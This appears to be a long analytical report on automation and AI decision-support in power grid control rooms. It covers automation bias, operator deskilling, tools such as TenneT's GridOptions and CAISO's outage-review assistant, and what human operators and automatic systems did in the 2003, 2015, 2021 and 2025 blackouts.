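The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt largely with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to operators, who then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour when little is happening, and their skills fade without use. An operator who has been running a process knows what it has just been doing, but one who has only been watching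 may have to work that out before taking over. Researchers call these difficulties the out-of-the-loop problem.

Automation handles the easy cases and leaves the difficult ones to the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. The automated plants of the time also relied on supervisors who had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that experience. On the grid, too, good results from operators who have planned switching by hand for years may not hold for people who start their careers with an AI tool.

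Later experiments broadly support Bainbridge. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the software chose actions as well as analysing information, as many of the new grid tools do.

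Some of the best field data on skill loss come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun using machine learning to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the tool found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the tool may not have caused the whole drop. A utility could look for a similar effect by testing its operators in a simulator, without AI advice, before and after introducing an AI system.

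### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) cites a study in which this bias made people in a simulated process plant worse at diagnosing faults in the automation and increased their workload. In the Sandia experiment, a grid operator followed a plan meant for a different outage. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to prefer human judgement even when the software would do better.

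An operator who reviews proposals can make both errors. Let *p* be the share of the software's proposals that are right, *c* the share of bad proposals the operator catches, and *w* the share of good proposals the operator wrongly rejects. If every rejected bad proposal leads to a good decision and every rejected good one to a bad decision, review increases the number of good decisions only when:

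*c* × (1 − *p*) > *w* × *p*

Suppose the operator catches half of the bad proposals:

| Proposals that are right | Share of good proposals the operator can reject before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

As the software improves, the operator has to be more selective but gets less practice at spotting its mistakes. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but on a grid they aren't. If a bad switching action could cause a blackout and rejecting a good one only costs some money, a much more suspicious operator may still be worth having.

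### Keeping operators ready

Utilities already use simulators to let operators practise rare events. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of its position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Grid operators may likewise need more practice at diagnosis than at operating switches. However, as Bainbridge recognised, simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has anticipated.

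Bainbridge also suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who did the engine task themselves for ten minutes detected more of the automation's later failures than those who only monitored it. This is good evidence that manual control improves monitoring for the next hour or so, but not that it preserves skills over several years. On a grid, manual periods would be easiest to fit into planning for the next day, when an operator has time to draft a plan before looking at the software's.

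Early warnings would help if the software could predict its own failures, but even the two best agents in the alarm competition often gave no usable warning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues favour tools that show the evidence for and against several options, because an operator who can only accept or reject one recommendation may rely on it too much or too little. This principle is reasonable, and TenneT's GridOptions follows it.

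### How GridOptions finds several plans

TenneT first applied GridOptions to part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations. Many solar parks want to connect there because land is cheap. The tool recommends only topology actions. The first version uses optimisation, not machine learning, although its developers call it AI. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool* how it works:

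1. The software calculates the flow on every line for all the permitted substation arrangements throughout the next day, both with the network intact and after the loss of each important component. It uses a fast approximation and allows at most three substations to be split at once.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the network's limits for many hours, so that operators do not have to switch constantly.
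3. It searches for the best sequence of arrangements. Each sequence has a cost, which is a weighted sum of line loading, the number of times operators must switch, and the complexity of the switching. The software repeats the search with many different weights, because a plan with very low loading may need a lot of switching.
4. It groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another and do well on at least one objective.
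5. TenneT's usual network simulator checks these plans with a full calculation, and the operator compares them on a dashboard.

In these calculations, fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. Viebahn and Kop's team also reports that these plans were much better than the ones operators often considered, but gives no figures for the comparison.

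Calculating a new set of plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which the software tests against each day's forecast. The developers and operators review the list periodically, perhaps once a month. Using a fixed list makes the tool less flexible but lets operators become familiar with the plans.

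*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) develops a method that finds every plan that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It covers 24 hours quickly enough for day-ahead planning, but has been tried on only one day, which was highly congested. A full list also worsens the problem of having too many plans to choose from, unless the software helps operators narrow the list.

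### Eight operators try the tool

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded equipment and choosing a remedy. Nobody failed a task, and four operators completed everything without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often.

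| Measure | Average score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The researchers chose two of the three operators in the smaller group because they had done especially well on the first tasks. Their usability scores therefore probably overstate what all eight would have reported. A workload of zero also suggests that the test was easy. We cannot infer from it how the tool would perform during a storm, when operators must handle phone calls and several overloaded lines at once.

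The trust score combines several things. The operators were not very familiar with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but were positive about its potential to help them. More trust would not necessarily be better, because operators should trust good plans and distrust bad ones. The test could not measure whether they did, because it included no bad plans.

The study shows that the operators could use GridOptions. It does not compare overloads, costs or outages with and without the tool, so it cannot show that the grid ran better.

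### Letting operators steer the search

An operator may reject a plan for a reason the software does not account for. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would use proposed switching arrangements and, if not, why, then turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. Each new constraint removes a known reason for rejecting plans, so operators should have to reject fewer of them. But this method only captures reasons that someone has already encountered or imagined.

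Stef Koster observed TenneT's control room over two half-shifts and saw how much checking operators do. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes a line whose loading rose to 110 percent of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator prepared a backup plan and waited. When the loading reached 120 percent, the operator worked out two ways to reroute the power, simulated both and rejected them as inadequate.

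GridOptions uses the same kind of forecast, so a plan it had prepared the evening before might not have covered this overload. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why congestion would occur. Operators compared them with live measurements, weather and electricity prices to find the cause. This took a lot of time and effort, but it kept operators aware of what was happening on the grid. A tool that did all the checking would save time but could weaken that awareness.

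Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose that operators guide the optimiser instead of only choosing from its results. The guidance would depend on how much time they have:

- After a sudden failure, the operator tells the software to look at one region and answer within five minutes, then chooses a plan.
- Later the same day, the operator fixes the arrangement of one substation and asks the software to optimise the others. The operator can repeat this to build a plan in stages, and set an alert for when conditions exceed what the plan can handle.
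- For the next day, the operator picks two conflicting forecasts, gets plans for each, and asks the software to test each set of plans under the other forecast.

This would keep operators more active than approving a finished plan would, and it might make them more willing to use the tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers slightly. But an operator can also steer the search away from the best plan. Koster and colleagues designed these procedures with TenneT's operators for a future tool, and did not measure whether the procedures improve decisions.

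### Can an expert tell when the software is wrong?

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested whether an expert could learn when to distrust a machine learning classifier. The classifier examined one-minute recordings of disturbances on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States, and classified each as a generator trip (a sudden disconnection) or something else.

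An engineer had labelled 207 real events from the second half of 2018. The error counts that Fallon and colleagues give imply these results:

| What happened | Classifier reported a trip | Classifier reported another event |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trip (42) | 34 | 8 |
| Another event (165) | 28 | 137 |

That is 83 percent correct, close to the 85 percent reliability the researchers report. A program that always reported "another event" would have been right 80 percent of the time but would have missed every trip. When the classifier reported a trip, it was wrong 45 percent of the time. An operator would need to know that error rate, which the overall figure doesn't show.

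One expert, a former trainer of control-room operators, studied 62 of the events, knowing which ones the classifier had got wrong. The expert then examined another 62 without that information and rated from 0 to 1 how likely the classifier was to be right about each. For example, an event with a large spike got 0.6 because the classifier had been right about three of five similar events.

The expert's ratings did not significantly predict the classifier's errors (p = 0.29). If anything, the classifier was slightly less likely to be right when the expert was more confident. The classifier's own confidence score did predict its errors (p = 0.002). Averaging that score with the expert's ratings gave a slightly stronger statistical result (p < 0.001), while averaging in a novice's ratings did not help.

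This is weak evidence that an expert adds anything. The classifier was wrong about only 14 of the 62 events, and the researchers did not test the combined score on new ones. A smaller p-value also does not measure how much better the predictions were. Yet PNNL (2023) reported in a press release about the same 124 events that the expert's input predicted the algorithm's decisions "with much greater accuracy". In a later article, PNNL (2024) called the 85 percent a confidence score, but it is the classifier's overall reliability.

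PNNL's *Expert Derived Confidence* describes the ratings as a way to help operators decide when to rely on the classifier, but no operator used them for that purpose in the experiment. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure operators' trust and workload when a neural network helps them assess possible failures, but reported on only one pilot participant.

The expert's failure is more informative than the slight improvement from averaging. After studying the classifier's mistakes, the expert spent three hours on 62 ratings and still could not predict when the classifier would be wrong. One person's result is not conclusive, but it shows that expert knowledge of the grid may not be enough to supervise a machine learning tool. Fallon and colleagues sensibly planned to give future experts repeated tests with feedback.

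### Reviewing outage requests in California

CAISO's pilot language-model assistant helps staff review requests to take equipment out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, because every request needs checking and a single mistake can have serious consequences. They expected the tool to speed up reviews if it met its performance targets, and to leave engineers more time for difficult problems.

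By 2026 the tool was in production. OATI, which built it, reports a workload of more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day across much of the western United States. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. One of the tool's agents writes a nightly report on possible problems, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change.

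Neither CAISO's account nor OATI's includes the number of faulty requests the tool misses. When an audience at an engineering conference asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a second check. That check is useful only if people still look for problems the tool has not flagged.

Suppose 14 of a day's 700 requests contain a serious mistake. Reviewers working alone would miss three, and the tool alone would miss four. If reviewers stay just as careful when they use the tool, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's, together they miss fewer than one a day. If reviewers check only what the tool flags, they miss at least four, more than they would miss working alone. CAISO could find out which is happening by hiding the tool's findings on a random sample of requests until reviewers have recorded their own.

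### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no clear difference, which is discouraging for designers who hope either will prevent automation bias.

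In these experiments, people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Much of the AI tested was far weaker than today's, so AI probably now outperforms people at more tasks.

A medical trial with a stronger model found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, perhaps because they did not know how to use it or when to believe it.

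Control rooms differ from these experiments in ways that favour operators. In most laboratory tasks, the person and the AI see the same information, so the person has little to add when the AI is better at analysing it. A grid operator, however, may know from a telephone call that a crew is still working on a line. The operator can also test a plan in a simulator before using it, and may be able to ask colleagues. Software is almost certainly better at choosing among thousands of substation arrangements, but the operator may be better at noticing that one of them is unsafe today.

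Other differences make the operator's job harder. Laboratory participants typically see the AI make several mistakes within an hour, which gives them a reason to stay suspicious. A grid operator might see only good plans for months before seeing a bad one, possibly during an emergency. The laboratory results could therefore underestimate automation bias in control rooms.

TenneT could test this directly, because its developers have records of congested days and a simulator that calculates the effect of any plan. They could have operators plan some days alone and others with GridOptions, include a few plans that look good but would cause an overload, and compare the results of both approaches with those of the software's highest-ranked plan. If operators with the tool had fewer overloads than the software alone, their approval would be worth the time it takes. If they had more, TenneT would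 do better to have them supply missing information before the calculation than approve its result.

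## What people and automatic systems did in major blackouts

None of the studies of AI advice tested grid operators in a real emergency. Blackout investigations provide the best record of how people and automatic systems perform while a grid is failing. The four events examined here had different causes: unnoticed line failures in North America in 2003, a cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015, a power shortage in Texas in 2021, and a voltage surge in Spain and Portugal in 2025. AI controlled none of these grids. The automatic systems were mostly relays and other equipment that follow fixed rules, and the software that shows operators what is happening.

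### North America, 2003: an hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout struck an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, on the network of a utility called FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the full sequence, of which these are the main steps:

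| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and nothing tells the operators |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line sags into a tree, and relays disconnect it |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines fail in the same way |
| From 15:39 | Smaller lines start to fail under the extra load |
| 16:06 | A relay disconnects the Sammis–Star line, which is overloaded but has no fault |
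| 16:13 | The failures stop spreading |

Measurements were still reaching the control room, but the operators relied on alarms to know which ones needed attention. When neighbouring companies telephoned about problems, FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not believe anything serious was wrong. They recognised the software failure only after 15:40. The company's computer staff had known for about an hour that a server had crashed, but had not told them.

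MISO, the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, might have noticed instead. But an analyst there had turned off the state estimator's automatic runs to fix a problem, and then forgot to turn them back on. Further problems kept the tool out of use for most of the afternoon.

The relays then made things worse. The relay on the Sammis–Star line measured high current and low voltage, as it would during a distant short circuit, so it opened the breaker. The line's flow moved to other lines, whose relays also opened their breakers. Most of the blackout then developed within about three minutes, far too fast for operators in several states to agree on a response.

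The Task Force concluded that by about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. FirstEnergy's operators did not attempt it, and the company had no automatic system to do it.

With working alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to act after the first of the three lines failed. They might still have acted badly, because the Task Force also blamed operator error and poor maintenance, and recommended better training (Oil & Gas Journal, *Task force*, 2004). But either of two measures that don't require AI would have given them a much better chance. One is a simple program that lists the disconnected lines and runs separately from the alarm software. The other is automatic load shedding in response to low voltage.

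### Ukraine, 2015: manual switching after a cyberattack

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to nearly 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describes the attack. The attackers had entered the companies' networks months earlier, using infected email attachments and stolen passwords. At about 3:35 p.m. they started opening breakers remotely with the operators' own control software. At one company they disconnected 30 substations.

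Operators could see the breakers opening but could not stop them. The attackers also disabled devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room. The attackers flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages.

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Supply from the 30 substations returned after about three hours. The companies had to run their networks under constraints afterwards, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

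Remote control had let a small group of attackers open breakers across a wide area within minutes. An AI controller would not have helped once the attack was under way, because its commands would have passed through the same disabled devices. The attackers might also have been able to use it. Software that looked for unusual activity on the companies' networks could have been more useful, since the attackers had been in those networks for months.

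Manual switching worked because the breakers had local controls and the companies had people who could reach them and operate them safely. Ten crews can visit 30 substations in an afternoon, but two crews would have to visit 15 each. A utility that cuts its field staff because remote control is reliable may therefore save money every year but recover much more slowly from an attack. Manual operation is also a skill that fades without practice.

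### Texas, 2021: four minutes below the limit

In February 2021, severe cold disabled many Texas power stations and much of the gas supply that others needed. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the year's highest winter demand, was out of service for more than two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by FERC, the federal energy regulator. With too little supply, the grid's frequency fell below its normal 60 hertz.

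*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the full report by the regulator FERC and the North American reliability standards body NERC, describes how grid operators responded as power stations failed. At about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, operators at ERCOT, the Texas system operator, began ordering local utilities to cut off customers. More power stations failed, and at 1:51 the grid's frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many of the remaining power stations would have disconnected automatically. The operators ordered utilities to disconnect much more demand, and the frequency rose above 59.4 hertz again after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

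Automatic load shedding was the backup, but its first stage would have started only at 59.3 hertz. The frequency fell to 59.302 and then recovered. If it had settled at 59.35, for example, the load-shedding relays would not have acted before the power stations' timers ran out. The operators therefore covered a gap between two automatic systems. If the frequency had fallen slightly further, the relays would have cut off customers within seconds and might have saved the grid too, so a total blackout was not certain without the operators.

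Engineers could have closed the gap by having relays start shedding load at 59.4 hertz after a short delay, which would have been faster and more predictable than telephone orders. But low frequency was only part of the emergency. The load shedding had to continue for 70.5 hours and reached 20,000 megawatts, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*. A federal report quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* calls it the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

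Some of that load shedding reduced the supply of electricity further. ERCOT had not anticipated that the load shedding would cut power to gas production and processing, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*. Nobody knows how much this reduced the gas supply, because many of the facilities were not on any list of critical customers. An AI system working from the same lists would have cut them off too. To prevent this, someone had to find out before the storm which customers the power stations depended on.

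Better grid control, human or automatic, could not have thawed the frozen equipment in Texas. At the worst point, on 16 February, weather made 27,472 megawatts of capacity unavailable, while frequency problems accounted for only 1,260 megawatts, according to T&D World's *ERCOT files preliminary report with Texas regulators on February extreme weather event*.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse in 84 seconds

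The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe in which high voltage caused power stations to disconnect one after another. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Two experts from operators that the blackout had not affected led the panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report, which attributes the blackout to many interacting factors.

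Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. In Spain, operators switched them on and off by hand. The timeline below combines the panel's findings with the system operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

| Time | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second | Operators connect more lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and fix the flow on the direct-current link to France. Voltage is low, so they switch off some reactors |
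| 12:16 | The swings return | Operators switch off more reactors |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing affects the wider European grid | Operators connect more lines and cut exports to France and Portugal |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage recovers and continues to rise | Operators switch some reactors on again and ask gas power stations to prepare to start |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising fast | Operators have no time to connect the remaining reactors |
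| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation | Its protection acts automatically |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts of wind and solar disconnects | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses | |

### How the operators' measures affected the voltage

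The measures against the swings raised the voltage. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power, but a lightly loaded one produces it, which raises the voltage. Connecting more lines spread the flow more thinly, and cutting exports reduced it. Red Eléctrica acknowledges that both measures raised the voltage, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The voltage was still within Spain's limits afterwards.

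The export cuts also reduced output from solar power stations in the south. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. The generation behind the Granada transformer was supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. At that ratio, each 100-megawatt cut in solar output removes about 46 megavars of absorption when rising voltage makes more absorption necessary.

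The operators still had good reason to respond to the swings, which could have separated parts of the European grid if they had grown. They followed a procedure agreed with RTE. But it is unclear how much their measures helped against the faster swing. Red Eléctrica describes the measures as effective, yet it also states that this swing came from outside the grid's natural behaviour, probably from one solar power station, and ended when that station stabilised. Investigators worked this out afterwards. If a monitoring tool had located the source during the event, operators might have adjusted one power station instead of changing flows across the country. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the panel recommends better monitoring for this purpose.

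Switching off reactors was reasonable while the voltage was low, but reconnecting them later took time. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. The other 42 percent was available, but operators had to choose which reactors to connect and switch them on by hand.

### Could automatic control have prevented the collapse?

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the chain of disconnections. The panel also recommends taking control of shunt reactors away from operators and automating it.

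To act before the first large loss, automatic switching would have had to respond to the speed of the voltage rise or to a voltage below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts. The voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was about 418 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected.

Continuous voltage control by power stations would also have helped, and it too works without an operator's approval. The rules required conventional power stations to provide it, but several absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Bialek (2026) counts only ten such stations providing it that day, few of them in the south. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid needed. A fairly simple decision-support tool could have alerted them to the shortfall well before noon.

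Spain has since begun to use renewable plants to control voltage. By October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 gigawatts of them, about 46 percent of those able to do so, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026).

Existing automation contributed to the collapse. At many power stations, the protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and some stations disconnected too early or without the required delay. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of power. Red Eléctrica reports that it made the voltage problem worse, since disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines. The direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France while Spain was running short, because it was still in the fixed-flow mode that operators had chosen to calm the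 swings.

Operators could have made a difference earlier in the day. The quickest suitable gas power station needed 90 minutes to start, so they would have had to call it by 11:03, an hour before the first large swing. They also had an earlier opportunity. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another replaced it overnight. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Red Eléctrica studied the grid on the morning of the blackout and decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

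It is still disputed whether that was a mistake. Red Eléctrica says there were no signs at noon of what followed, and that generators did not do their part. The large utilities' association says Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with less conventional generation than on any other day that year, despite repeated warnings about voltage, as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports. Both have an interest in blaming the other, and the panel did not assign responsibility. But Red Eléctrica's claim that there were no signs is hard to accept in full. Shortly after 11:00, voltage had risen by about 30 kilovolts at some substations, and two of the railway company's transformers had disconnected. Red Eléctrica's own report describes this as a prelude to what could have happened later elsewhere.

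### How long people had

| Stage of the event | Possible decision | Time available | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, from the first of the three line failures to the loss of Sammis–Star | Cut off customers or change power stations' output | About 60 minutes | Operators did not know about the failures for most of that time |
| North America, final spread | Separate the affected area | About 3 minutes, with many failures seconds apart | Relays acted alone |
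| Ukraine, while attackers opened breakers | Disconnect the remote controls | Minutes | Operators had lost control |
| Texas, below 59.4 hertz | Order more load shedding | 9 minutes | Frequency recovered after 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Spain, from the first large swing to the fast rise in voltage | Calm the swings and prepare more voltage control | 29 minutes | The swings stopped, but the gas stations could not start in time |
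| Spain, from the fast rise to the first large loss | Connect reactors | 57 seconds | Too short for manual switching |
| Spain, from the first large loss to falling out of step | None realistic | 22 seconds | Automatic systems acted but failed |

The operators in Ohio had more than six times as long to respond as those in Texas and did much worse. The Texas operators knew what was wrong and had a prepared remedy that took effect within minutes, while the Ohio operators spent most of their hour unaware of the problem. A fair comparison of people and software should therefore measure the response time from when the necessary information becomes available, and include the time the remedy takes to work.

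A more skilled operator would have made little difference during the last 84 seconds in Spain, because only equipment that was already connected and correctly set could have responded. Skilled people would have mattered earlier, when they chose the settings and decided which power stations to run. Agents trained in the simulated grids have not faced anything this fast, because the whole collapse would have fitted inside one five-minute step.

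### Restoring supply after a total blackout

After a total blackout, operators have hours to make decisions, rather than seconds or minutes. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls used in starting up. Operators can bring it in from a neighbouring country or use black-start stations, which start without outside power.

A black-start station energises a line and supplies a small group of customers. Operators then alternate between adding customers and adding generation, forming an island. They have to keep each step small. If an island has a single 200-megawatt power station with the common 5 percent governor setting, adding 20 megawatts of demand, a tenth of the station's capacity, makes the frequency settle half a percent lower, at 49.75 hertz. On the normal European grid, the same 20 megawatts would have no noticeable effect. A long line with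 no load can also raise the voltage too far. To join two islands, operators have to match their frequency and voltage and connect them when their alternating currents are in step.

Spain used both methods in 2025. France and Morocco supplied power from outside, and by 15:30 eight black-start islands were running, according to Power Peak Digest. Several other attempts to start islands failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that 99.95 percent of Spanish demand was restored by 07:00.

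Telephone and radio failures at local network companies and power stations slowed the restoration, according to Power Magazine, although the system operators' own telephones and radios kept working. Some black-start stations were also hard to start. Solar panels that nobody could monitor or control disturbed the islands, because panels that reconnect by themselves suddenly reduce the demand a small island has to supply.

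Software could do more of this work, such as deciding how large the next block of customers should be, checking the voltage before anyone energises a line, and producing a new plan when an island fails. But its instructions would depend on the same communications, and it could not repair a station that would not start. It could settle which company should control the frequency of a newly joined island only if the companies had agreed on that beforehand. A restoration system that ran without people would also need reliable remote control of equipment belonging to many separate owners, which Spain did not have.

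The panel wants realistic tests of black-start stations every three years and communications that work for at least 24 hours without public networks. It also wants system operators, local network companies and power stations to hold joint exercises. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that Spain's energy regulator has since criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. If operators have never practised the whole process, their performance in 2025 is a poor guide to what trained operators could do. Developers of an AI system would face the same lack of tests and have few real restorations to learn from.

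### Why blackout reports are a biased sample

Investigators examine blackouts much more thoroughly than emergencies that someone prevented. European rules require an expert panel only for incidents above a certain severity. Voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds, according to the part of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026). A voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds to count under the severity classification. If operators or equipment had ended the surge after 16 seconds, there might never have been a public investigation.

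This makes it risky to judge a replacement for operators by replaying the blackouts they failed to prevent. Suppose operators fail in five of 100 emergencies, and software would fail in three of the same 100, all of them cases the operators handled. In a replay of the five blackouts, the software would prevent every one, but across all 100 emergencies it would allow three others. If it instead failed in ten of the cases the operators handled, the replay would give the same result, even though the software would double the number of blackouts.

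The same bias works against automation. Relays routinely disconnect faulty lines correctly, and nobody writes a long report when they do. An account of only the relays in the 2003 blackout would make relays seem much less useful than they are.

On 8 January 2021, the continental European grid split into two parts for an hour, with no major effect on consumers' supply. ENTSO-E (2021) credits quick coordination between system operators. Automatic systems also helped by disconnecting large industrial customers in France and Italy that had agreed to this in advance. The success therefore came from people and automatic systems together, and their contributions are hard to separate.

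Investigators also know that a blackout followed, so a line failure at 15:05 or a voltage rise at 11:00 looks like an obvious warning in their reports. Operators see many similar events that lead to nothing. To test whether software would have spotted the warning, researchers would have to run it on ordinary days too and count its false alarms. Missing data adds uncertainty. Gouverneur reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network companies and power stations, and had to estimate how much small-scale generation disconnected.

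Four famous emergencies cannot show how often operators or automatic systems fail. They are better evidence about specific mechanisms, for example that manual reactor switching is too slow to counter a voltage surge. Even if the blackout was unusual, that finding applies to any similar grid, because the same surge would still develop faster than operators could respond by hand. It also suggests that faster automatic control can prevent some of the emergencies in which people now seem indispensable.

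Better records of minor incidents would reduce the bias. The panel recommends that network companies check every unexpected disconnection of a power station during normal operation. If they also recorded what the operator did and what an AI system would have done with the same information, they could compare the two in hundreds of cases without waiting for another blackout.

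## Setting goals and limits for automated control

In Spain, protection settings at many power stations were wrong, and in Texas, utilities worked from incomplete lists of critical customers. People had decided on those settings and lists long before the emergencies. Tuning an automated system to a company's goals and to society's involves several kinds of decision, and years in a control room help with only some of them. This weakens the argument that utilities should keep experienced staff because only they can do the tuning.

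### What people have to set

Before software can control part of a grid, someone has to make at least six kinds of choice.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective and weights | How much extra cost is acceptable to save a megawatt-hour of wind power |
| Hard limits | The highest current a line may carry |
| Safety margins | Enough spare supply to cover the loss of the largest power station |
| Actions allowed without approval | The software may reduce a wind farm's output but may not cut off customers |
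| Conditions for handing back control | The software stops and alerts an operator if a switch fails to respond three times |
| Tests before an update | The new version must handle last year's faults without overloading a line |

Hard limits sometimes conflict, which leaves an optimiser with no solution. When this happened, CAISO's real-time market software used to leave the affected power station or battery out of the calculation. Since November 2025 it has instead relaxed the limit it could not meet by just enough to find a solution, according to the January edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). CAISO accepts that the unit may occasionally be unable to follow the resulting instruction. Engineers have to decide which limits software may relax. Slightly exceeding a battery's limit might leave the grid a few megawatts short, but exceeding a power line's limit could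 make the line sag into a tree.

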